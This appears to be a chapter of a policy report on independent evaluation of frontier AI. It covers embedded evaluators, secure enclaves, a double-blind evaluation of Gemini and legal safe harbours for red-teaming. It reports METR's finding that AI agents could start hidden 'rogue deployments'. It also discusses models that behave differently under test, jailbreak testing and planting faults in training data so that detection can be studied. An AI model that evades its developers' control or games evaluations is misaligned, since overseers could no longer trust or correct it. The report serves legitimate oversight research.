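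Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and could use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

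OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors followed on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), praises the choice of organisations and the planned investigations, but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate White House accord, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the programme will lead to fuller access. OpenAI hasn't yet kept the pledge, but it is too early to say that it has broken it, since the company calls this a first phase.

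Some critics doubt that even full access would be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

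Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority over the company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can remove its evaluators, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges's conclusion still goes too far. METR found real weaknesses during its pilot at Anthropic, and evaluators who can't give orders can still tell the public what they found, as long as the company lets them publish enough for people to judge.

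### When companies approve the evidence

METR had already faced this problem in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire.

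METR prepared a private report for each company, as its law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) also describes. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. They didn't have the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which the agents would keep running without people's knowledge.

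Letting a company approve which evidence is published does much less damage than letting it approve the conclusions, but it can still skew what readers see. Suppose METR has ten pieces of non-public evidence, five reassuring and five worrying. If the company approves all the reassuring ones and only two of the worrying ones, five of the seven published pieces (71%) will be reassuring, compared with half of the full set. There is no reason to expect this bias if the company withholds evidence only because it contains trade secrets, but readers can't tell why evidence was withheld.

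The effect on credibility therefore depends on what the report concludes. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own risks, so METR's warning about rogue deployments is more believable because it remained in the report after the companies' review. A reassuring conclusion would deserve more suspicion. Evaluators who depend on invitations may also soften a report before any company asks them to, and a company's approval of the final text wouldn't reveal that they had.

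It also matters whether readers know that something is missing. METR removed some context from the Frontier Risk Report without marking each omission. It was more open about omissions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

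METR had the right to say when Anthropic redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is an improvement, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning. That matters especially here because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

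One remedy would be to let a second outsider read the full version, check whether each redaction protected a genuine secret and whether the evidence supported the conclusions, and publish a short statement. This arrangement would resemble the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS, and it would need the company's agreement. A tenured professor with no ties to the company would be a good candidate, since the job would take days rather than months.

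### What universities can do without an invitation

Any university group can score safety frameworks today. A useful first project would have two teams apply the 65 criteria separately and compare their results. If their scores often differed by ten points, the gap between Anthropic and Cohere would still be meaningful, but the order of companies near the median would be unreliable. Law students and social scientists could do much of this work and repeat it whenever a company revised its framework.

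The same approach would work for promises about embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz used public statements to compare OpenAI's pledge with its later announcement. Academics could do this systematically by turning Charnock and colleagues' recommendations into a checklist and publishing a quarterly comparison of each company's terms against it. They would depend on what companies and evaluators disclosed, but a refusal to disclose the terms would also be worth recording.

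Researchers can also use the claim inventory in their own papers without waiting for NeurIPS, and they can rerun any published safety test whose prompts and scoring rules are available. They need the developer's help to reproduce results that depend on a private model or withheld prompts.

Researchers need an invitation to review a frontier model's training run, but they can practise on another model without one. A university could train a small model, plant a fault in the training data, and keep every checkpoint and a log of its staff's decisions. Another team could then try to find the fault, first with only the final model, then with the checkpoints as well, and finally with the data and the log. This would measure how much each kind of evidence adds, which Apollo can't yet show. The results might not hold for frontier models, which are more capable and go through far more reinforcement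 learning.

Embedded assessment at a frontier developer needs either the company's consent or a law requiring it. None of the organisations Anthropic has named so far is a university. Academics could ask to join an existing team as specialists, since the AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to bring in a wider range of expertise. They could also gain experience inside a public project, such as the one that produced Apertus, which would have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

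## Can deep access be given without exposing secrets?

Evaluators who work inside a company can see a great deal, but the company can usually see their work too. If they run their tests on company computers, the developer may learn the questions they hoped to use on its next model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides' secrets, and finds that most proposals for safer access protect only the developer's.

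### What each side wants to hide

Developers guard their weights because training is expensive and because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. They also guard architectures, training methods and data, which competitors could copy. Some motives are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that secrecy about training data can help a company defend itself against copyright claims, and that secrecy about model versions would let it give evaluators a safer model than the one it sells.

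Developers have some reason to worry about giving outsiders access. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a project supported by Google, draws on 39 experts to identify seven security risks of outside evaluation. These include theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends.

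Evaluators' main secret is their test questions, which they want to keep out of training data. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) cites an assessment of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. AILuminate, MLCommons' own safety benchmark, scored 75. MLCommons runs it privately and keeps some prompts in reserve.

Scoring methods can be worth hiding too. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and to control emissions properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could not have done this so precisely if it had known less about the test.

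Some answers are also too dangerous to share. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with only a hash of each correct answer. A developer can hash its model's answer and see whether the hashes match. This works only if each correct answer has one exact form, and anyone can uncover a short answer by hashing every plausible guess.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with four sets. P is what a party wants to keep private and R is what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem if

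P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

The developer and the evaluator each want to hide something the other needs. Developers want to hide training data, for example, and evaluators want to hide test questions. Developers need assurance that evaluators are following the agreed rules, and the easiest way to get it is to read everything the evaluators type. If evaluators can provide that assurance another way, developers don't need to see the questions. Similarly, an arbitrary serial number could identify the model version under test without revealing how the developer built it.

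### Five ways to give access

| Method | Hidden from the evaluator | Hidden from the developer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Weights, internals and training details | Nothing the evaluator sends | Shallow tests; exposed questions |
| API with deeper functions | Weights | Nothing the evaluator sends | Engineering; possible leaks about the model's design |
| Supervised work on site | Whatever the company withholds | Very little, if the company owns the computers | Staff time and vetting |
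| Cryptographic proof | Weights | Nothing, in the designs Bucknall and colleagues reviewed | Heavy computation |
| Secure enclave | Weights and some code | Prompts and answers | Legal agreements and code review; trust in the hardware |

An ordinary API gives evaluators no privacy, since every prompt reaches the developer as plain text. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't retain their data, but outsiders may have no way to verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

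An API with deeper functions is a form of structured access, in which the developer lets outsiders do more with a model but controls how they do it. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out which functions they needed. Some interviewees had dropped projects because they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because they knew too little about the model's training. Ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, though researchers expected to need more for future models.

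Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API that offers logits, a choice of sampling algorithms, fine-tuning and more information about each model. It would also include families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, and keep old versions available so that researchers could repeat experiments after the company replaced a model. The core functions don't include reading or changing activations, although the interviewees thought interpretability (research into how models work internally) could become crucial for evaluation. The interviewees disagreed about how soon its methods would be reliable enough.

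Deeper functions can leak secrets even if the weights never leave the company. To produce logits, a language model multiplies its last activation, h, by a fixed table of weights, W:

logits = W × h.

Suppose the model has 100,000 possible tokens and h contains 4,000 numbers. Each set of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 columns of W. A tester who collects somewhat more than 4,000 sets will find that the later ones are combinations of earlier ones, and can use this to work out the size of h, which the developer may have kept secret. Activations and gradients can reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering parts of a model from them. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could plausibly control the risk from logits, and that developers might be able to detect the systematic queries this attack requires.

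Someone also has to decide who gets access to these functions. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls for an independently mediated programme, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to permit. Either arrangement would help academics who want to study a company that dislikes their research, although the developer's servers would still receive their prompts.

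During on-site work, developers can protect their secrets with escorts, temporary accounts and logs of every file an evaluator opens, but those logs can expose the evaluator's methods. A trusted intermediary could protect both sides by holding both the model and the evaluator's questions. This needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control.

### Proofs about a hidden model

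A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, c, before a test. When an evaluator sends prompt x and receives answer y, the developer would prove that it knows weights W for which

H(W) = c and model(W, x) = y.

A developer could give an evaluator a proof that an answer came from the model the developer had committed to, without revealing the model's weights. If the developer also gave customers such proofs, they could confirm that they were using the model the evaluators had tested.

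A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require evaluators to trust the developer's computers, but it takes a lot of computation. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token, and the proof has to account for all of them. Charnock and colleagues expect that both proofs and enclaves will need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale. The proof also doesn't hide the prompt from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues discuss two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs, and both assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

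### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also issues a certificate so that outsiders can recognise the chip's signature. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. Someone who opened the machine and read that memory would find only scrambled data.

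The owner could still run a different program from the one it promised, which attestation is meant to expose. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the full set of hashes. Before sending any data, the outsider checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and looks for a random number they just supplied, which proves that nobody has reused an old report.

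A hash shows that software is unchanged, not that it is safe. Outsiders therefore need to read the source code and build it themselves to see whether they get the same hash. If the build is reproducible, everyone who does this honestly will get the same one.

A cloud company and a chip manufacturer would normally have to work together to cheat, but this protection is not absolute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) notes that earlier secure hardware had weaknesses, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Outsiders also can't rebuild the chip's lowest-level software, because the manufacturer keeps its source code private.

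This protects one customer from a cloud company. An evaluation has two customers who don't fully trust each other. They are like two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The millionaires could agree on a short program that compares their fortunes, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in their figure.

AI evaluations are harder because the code itself may be secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a method that lets each side redact parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two tables of numbers can't send anything over the internet, so an evaluator can allow it without knowing what the developer is adding.

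This argument works better for the evaluator's secrets than for the developer's. Addition and multiplication can't open a network connection. But the evaluator has to take some results out of the enclave, and those operations are enough to copy a weight into a result. The developer therefore also has to control what leaves.

### The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google and several partners announced that they had used this method on a proprietary model. They call the evaluation "double-blind", meaning that neither side could see the other's secrets. It used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, and followed these steps:

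1. The two sides agree to work together, and one of them starts the enclave. That side can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side requests a signed attestation report and checks the enclave's software.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark to write code against.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secret model or prompts over an encrypted connection.
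5. Each side reviews the other's code, including confirmation that the redacted parts use only approved functions. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen. It then shuts down.

The enclave ran on Google Cloud, with one H100 and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. AVERI, the evaluator, used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

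Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computation at less than 5%, which would add less than half an hour to a ten-hour test. They took the figure from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of the H100, not from the Gemini test. The time both sides spent negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code was a larger burden than the extra computation.

OpenMined had run a similar trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial tested the procedure without putting any real secrets at risk.

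| | 2024 trial | August 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows from a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts in a separate run |
| Enclave | H100 and AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud | H100 and Intel processor on Google's cloud |
| Code | Both sides could read it, including the model's architecture | AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code |
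| Attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA verified it | Google's services signed and verified the report |

The 2026 evaluation was an advance because both sides had something to lose. But the earlier trial was better designed in one respect, because neither Anthropic nor the UK institute verified the attestation. In 2026, the company whose model was being tested verified it.

### How far AVERI had to trust Google

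Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. In principle, an enclave should protect an evaluator's prompts even if the developer owns the machine. But if the developer also confirms which software is running, the evaluator has to trust the developer for part of the evidence. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. They still can't reproduce individual builds, because each uses private signing keys.

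The other weakness was the model's own code, which included some proprietary functions that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Trask and colleagues decided that rewriting the code to use only open-source components would take too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted the arrangement. The model's server communicated with the other software in the enclave through a local channel rather than a network connection, which should make an accidental leak less likely but can't rule out a deliberate one through code that nobody outside Google has read.

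Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true of this evaluation, and the protection is much stronger than a promise not to keep logs. But the protection also depended partly on Google's honesty, so "cannot" is a little too strong. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation and the rest come from organisations that took part, so a review by cryptographers with no role in the project would be valuable.

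AVERI also had to know that Google had supplied the right weights. Attestation identifies the software in an enclave, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights are the ones customers use. An evaluator could switch off random sampling, send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public API, and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution, but not a model that differed only on dangerous subjects.

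The public learned how the test worked but not how Gemini performed. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. An enclave doesn't require results to be kept secret, since it can release an overall score without revealing any prompts. Withholding the results is understandable for a first demonstration, but doing so routinely would fall short of ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government contribution to an international network of testers, which advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

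When tests are secret, the people most likely to notice a bad question never see it. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators. Evaluators could also publish retired prompts that aren't dangerous.

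### Does the method suit white-box research?

The AILuminate test was easy to specify in advance because the prompts, the model and the form of the answers were fixed, and nobody needed to see an activation. White-box research is rarely as easy to specify, because early findings can change what a researcher needs to examine next. For example, a researcher who finds something odd in layer 16 may spend the next week on layer 20.

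Every change of plan could require another approval. In the 2024 trial, the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve a simple evaluation and get the result, even with everyone on the same call. Of that time, transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Zhong and colleagues' AI agent tried 78 variations on their gradient method. Approving each one at the same pace would have added about 35 hours of meetings.

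The two sides could avoid most of those meetings by agreeing once on a set of operations that the researcher could combine freely. The 2024 team suggested using NNsight, the package behind NDIF, so that researchers could propose calculations without learning a model's full architecture. An approved list suits white-box methods because they consist mostly of ordinary arithmetic. The difficulty is that researchers could still take away information that exposes secrets.

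A score on 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most about 10 bits of information. Now suppose the researcher saves one activation for each question, with 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each. That comes to

1,000 × 8,000 × 16 = 128 million bits.

Most of those bits may be useless to a thief, but a developer can't easily tell which ones. Apollo Research's plan for outside tests of training checkpoints raises a similar problem, because evaluators would need to read large amounts of a model's written reasoning. According to MINT Research, Apollo would keep the work on machines the developer controls and limit how quickly data could leave them, which would protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's.

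Enclaves are therefore better suited to confirming a finding than to making one. Academics could experiment with open-weight models until they had a specific procedure, such as training a probe on 5,000 labelled examples and measuring its accuracy on another 1,000. They could then run that procedure on a closed model inside an enclave and take away only the accuracy figure. Researchers who didn't yet know what to look for would still need a research API or on-site access at the company.

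### Problems for cryptographers and systems researchers

Several of these weaknesses are ordinary research problems, and academics can study most of them with open-weight models on rented hardware. The most urgent is probably hidden code. Systems researchers could write open-source software that runs large models nearly as fast as the companies' own, which would leave developers with less to hide. Specialists in program verification could instead look for ways to prove that a hidden program sends nothing out of the enclave. One team could test either approach by concealing a leak in a model's code and asking another team to find it.

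It is harder to establish how much outsiders can learn about a model from approved results. Researchers can test this on an open-weight model, where they know the true weights, by measuring how much of them an attacker recovers from 100 activations, then from 10,000. Such experiments could help developers limit how much data each project may take away. An attack that fails today might succeed after someone improves it, so developers would also want mathematical guarantees. Limits based on those guarantees would probably be stricter and leave researchers with less data.

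Size is another obstacle, because holding a model with a trillion weights in memory takes at least 25 H100s, while the Gemini test used one. Processors in a cluster constantly exchange data, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model's design even if the data is encrypted. The 2024 team named this as a problem for future research. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves also still require everyone to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient if the evaluator is in Singapore and the developer is in California.

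The obvious goal for cryptographers is a proof that hides both the evaluator's prompts and the developer's weights, and is efficient enough to use with large models. Bucknall and colleagues would also like a guarantee that a developer isn't recording what evaluators send through an API, but they know of no work on this. Such a guarantee may be impossible with software alone, because any computer that can read a prompt can also copy it.

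University departments in several countries could start checking enclave software almost immediately. If the software is reproducible, they could rebuild every release using only public source code, and a single honest group could expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. Google would first have to separate its private signing keys from the software that outsiders need to rebuild, and let someone else verify the attestation.

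## May researchers test these systems lawfully?

Researchers need the developer's agreement to use an enclave or research API. Much academic testing starts without that agreement. A researcher opens an ordinary account, tries to make the product misbehave and publishes the result. This may break a contract and, depending on the method, an anti-hacking or copyright law. Even researchers who break neither usually have no right to information the developer keeps private.

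Each of these obstacles needs its own remedy. A developer can waive its terms of service but not a criminal law. Changing the law wouldn't restore a suspended account, and a researcher with full legal protection could still know nothing about how people use the product.

### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, including a usage policy that typically forbids jailbreaks, hate speech and help with weapons. A researcher testing whether a model will write hate speech has to ask for some, and so breaks the same rule as someone who wants to post it. The developer can then close the account or sue.

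*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere as of March 2024. Four of the seven companies had at least a partial safe harbour, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, rather than biased or dangerous answers from a model. Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

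The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest work, but withheld most of the details to protect them. One case was already public. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or a refund, costing him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

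Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers study milder faults because they fear a ban, and that some share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. It probably leaves out the people most affected, since someone who never started a project for fear of a ban would have had little to report.

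The survey is almost three years old and may not describe what these companies promise today. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the authors still found the scope ambiguous. A team planning a test should read the current terms of service, usage policy and vulnerability disclosure policy (the rules for reporting flaws), and save dated copies.

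Researchers can run open-weight models without an account, so they don't risk a ban, but the models still come with licences. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in certain intellectual-property lawsuits.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two voluntary commitments. Both would cover research into any unwanted behaviour, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids users from seeking.

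Under the **legal safe harbour**, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under anti-hacking law, not claim that they had broken digital locks, and waive any terms that would prohibit the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would state that the researcher had acted in good faith.

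The **technical safe harbour** would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would restore any accounts it suspended by mistake. It would set up a transparent appeals process and an access programme with independent review of proposals. It would also promise not to use possible harm to the company from the results as a reason to limit research.

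In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting services or destroying data;
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

These duties come from computer security, where a flaw often has a definite fix. They suit a jailbreak reasonably well but a finding of political bias less well, because the developer may dispute that the bias is a flaw, and a 90-day delay could keep the finding from voters until after an election. A good policy would therefore let researchers publish at once when the details wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

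A company's promise, however well worded, covers only civil claims by that company and doesn't bind prosecutors. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain material, especially certain images and video, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own for this kind of testing.

### Would bad actors claim protection?

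Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on people's conduct, so someone looking for help with malware couldn't gain it just by claiming to be a researcher. The safe harbour wouldn't make illegal conduct legal. A person who sold a jailbreak to criminals, or never reported it, would have broken the rules and couldn't rely on the safe harbour in court.

This is convincing for the legal safe harbour, since a court judges conduct afterwards and can look at all the evidence, but less convincing for protecting accounts from suspension. A developer has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut off a user who keeps asking about nerve agents, and a user later found to have acted in bad faith would still have the answers. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour, and they suggest two ways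 to handle it.

Researchers' use of these systems could be reviewed in advance, or afterwards through appeals. For review in advance, universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource would decide which researchers could use special API keys, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

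Vetting researchers in advance might take less time than reviewing appeals after accounts are suspended. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts in a month for asking about malware, 50 of them belong to researchers, and 2,000 users appeal. At 20 minutes per appeal, the developer's staff would need about 670 hours to find the 50 researchers. If universities had vetted them beforehand at an hour each, the work would have taken 50 hours and the researchers wouldn't have lost access.

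But developers could choose only a few friendly partners or leave out their critics, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers outside universities would also struggle to get a key, and Southen might have been left out for that reason. Appeals are slower but open to anyone, so developers should probably offer both and reserve advance review for the most dangerous subjects.

Neither arrangement would help a researcher who doesn't know about a restriction. Konwinski criticised an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which some users could have received worse answers without being told. A technical safe harbour should therefore forbid hidden restrictions as well as suspensions.

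### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with people who look for flaws in their software, published a standard safe harbour for AI on 20 January 2026. HackerOne (2026) said that legal ambiguity can slow responsible research. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), adopters agree to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

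This closely resembles Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbour. It seems to protect accounts less, because SiliconANGLE's list doesn't include restoring them or independently reviewing appeals.

HackerOne's framework applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, the bank can authorise tests of the chatbot but can't waive OpenAI's usage policy, and OpenAI might object to prompts that the bank allows. The framework would help researchers most if frontier developers adopted it themselves. SiliconANGLE's report on the launch doesn't name any adopters. HackerOne offers the framework to its customers and benefits commercially if more companies invite testing, but a shared standard would still save researchers from interpreting a different promise for each product.

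### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue, usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

The difficult question for researchers is whether breaking a website's terms also makes their access unauthorised. Sandvig, whose 2014 paper warned that using fake accounts might break computer-crime law, joined several other researchers in suing the US government over this question. In 2020, a federal judge concluded that merely violating a site's terms of service isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

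The Supreme Court narrowed the Act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had used his own login to look up a licence plate in return for money. The court held that, despite his improper motive, he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information. By the same logic, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts through a valid account is using a service open to them, for a purpose the company dislikes. But the court left open whether a limit that appears only in a contract or policy can ever make access unauthorised, so some risk remains.

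Companies have also accused people who test their models of hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. A doctoral student would find it harder to answer such an allegation than a newspaper with a large legal department.

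In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". The policy defines such research as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw. An academic testing whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women isn't looking for a security flaw in the ordinary sense. In comments for the White House science office, HackerOne (2025) wrote that the policy doesn't explicitly cover this kind of AI testing, and that it had urged the department to extend the policy. Even an extended policy wouldn't stop a company from suing the researcher.

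### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. For example, copying a short clip from a DVD for a lecture may be legal, but breaking the DVD's encryption to get it can still violate section 1201. The code inside an AI product can also be a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that getting around a product's safeguards might violate the section. Copyright owners can sue violators, and a person who violates the section wilfully and for commercial gain can face criminal charges.

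Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers requested an exemption for AI "trustworthiness" research, which would have covered biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs. Longpre and his co-author Kevin Klyman argued for it at a meeting with the Office that August. The Hacking Policy Council also took part, and its *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that all three wanted the exemption to extend beyond security and safety.

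In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused a proposed exemption for AI security research, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that one main reason was too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers. The other, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harms researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address those harms.

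The second reason is sound, since an exemption from section 1201 won't reopen an account that Midjourney has closed. The demand for evidence is harder to satisfy, because research that never happened leaves little record. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, had reached a different conclusion from the Copyright Office. In its account of the process, it called independent research into the latest AI technologies "critical".

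The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office's decision confirmed that common techniques for this research don't by themselves violate section 1201. That makes sense for a jailbreak written in ordinary English, which is entered like any other prompt and changes what the model writes without unlocking its code. A researcher facing a lawsuit could cite the Office's view, though a court wouldn't have to follow it. Alger, in Security Magazine, warns that less common techniques may still violate the section.

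The table gives a rough guide to the risks in the United States. The details of a case could change any of these answers.

| What the researcher does | Terms of service | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a jailbreak prompt from a valid account | Usually a breach | Probably a weak claim | Probably no violation |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Riskier, because the company has withdrawn permission | Unclear |
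| Gets into other users' data or the company's servers | A breach | A strong claim | Depends on whether there was a lock on copyrighted material |
| Runs an open-weight model on their own computer | The model's licence applies | No claim, because nobody else's computer is involved | Normally no lock to break |

Companies have recently tried to use section 1201 against automated collection of web pages. Google sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results, under that section. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the suit but allowed Google to file it again. Such suits could affect researchers who study AI search. For example, a team might use a script to collect 10,000 answers from an AI search engine to find out which news sites it cites. Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,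 stresses how much researchers and journalists depend on analysing material from the open web.

### The 2027 exemptions

The next round is already under way. The U.S. Copyright Office stopped accepting petitions for new exemptions on 24 August 2026 and published ten proposed classes for public comment on 28 October (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit their legal arguments and evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

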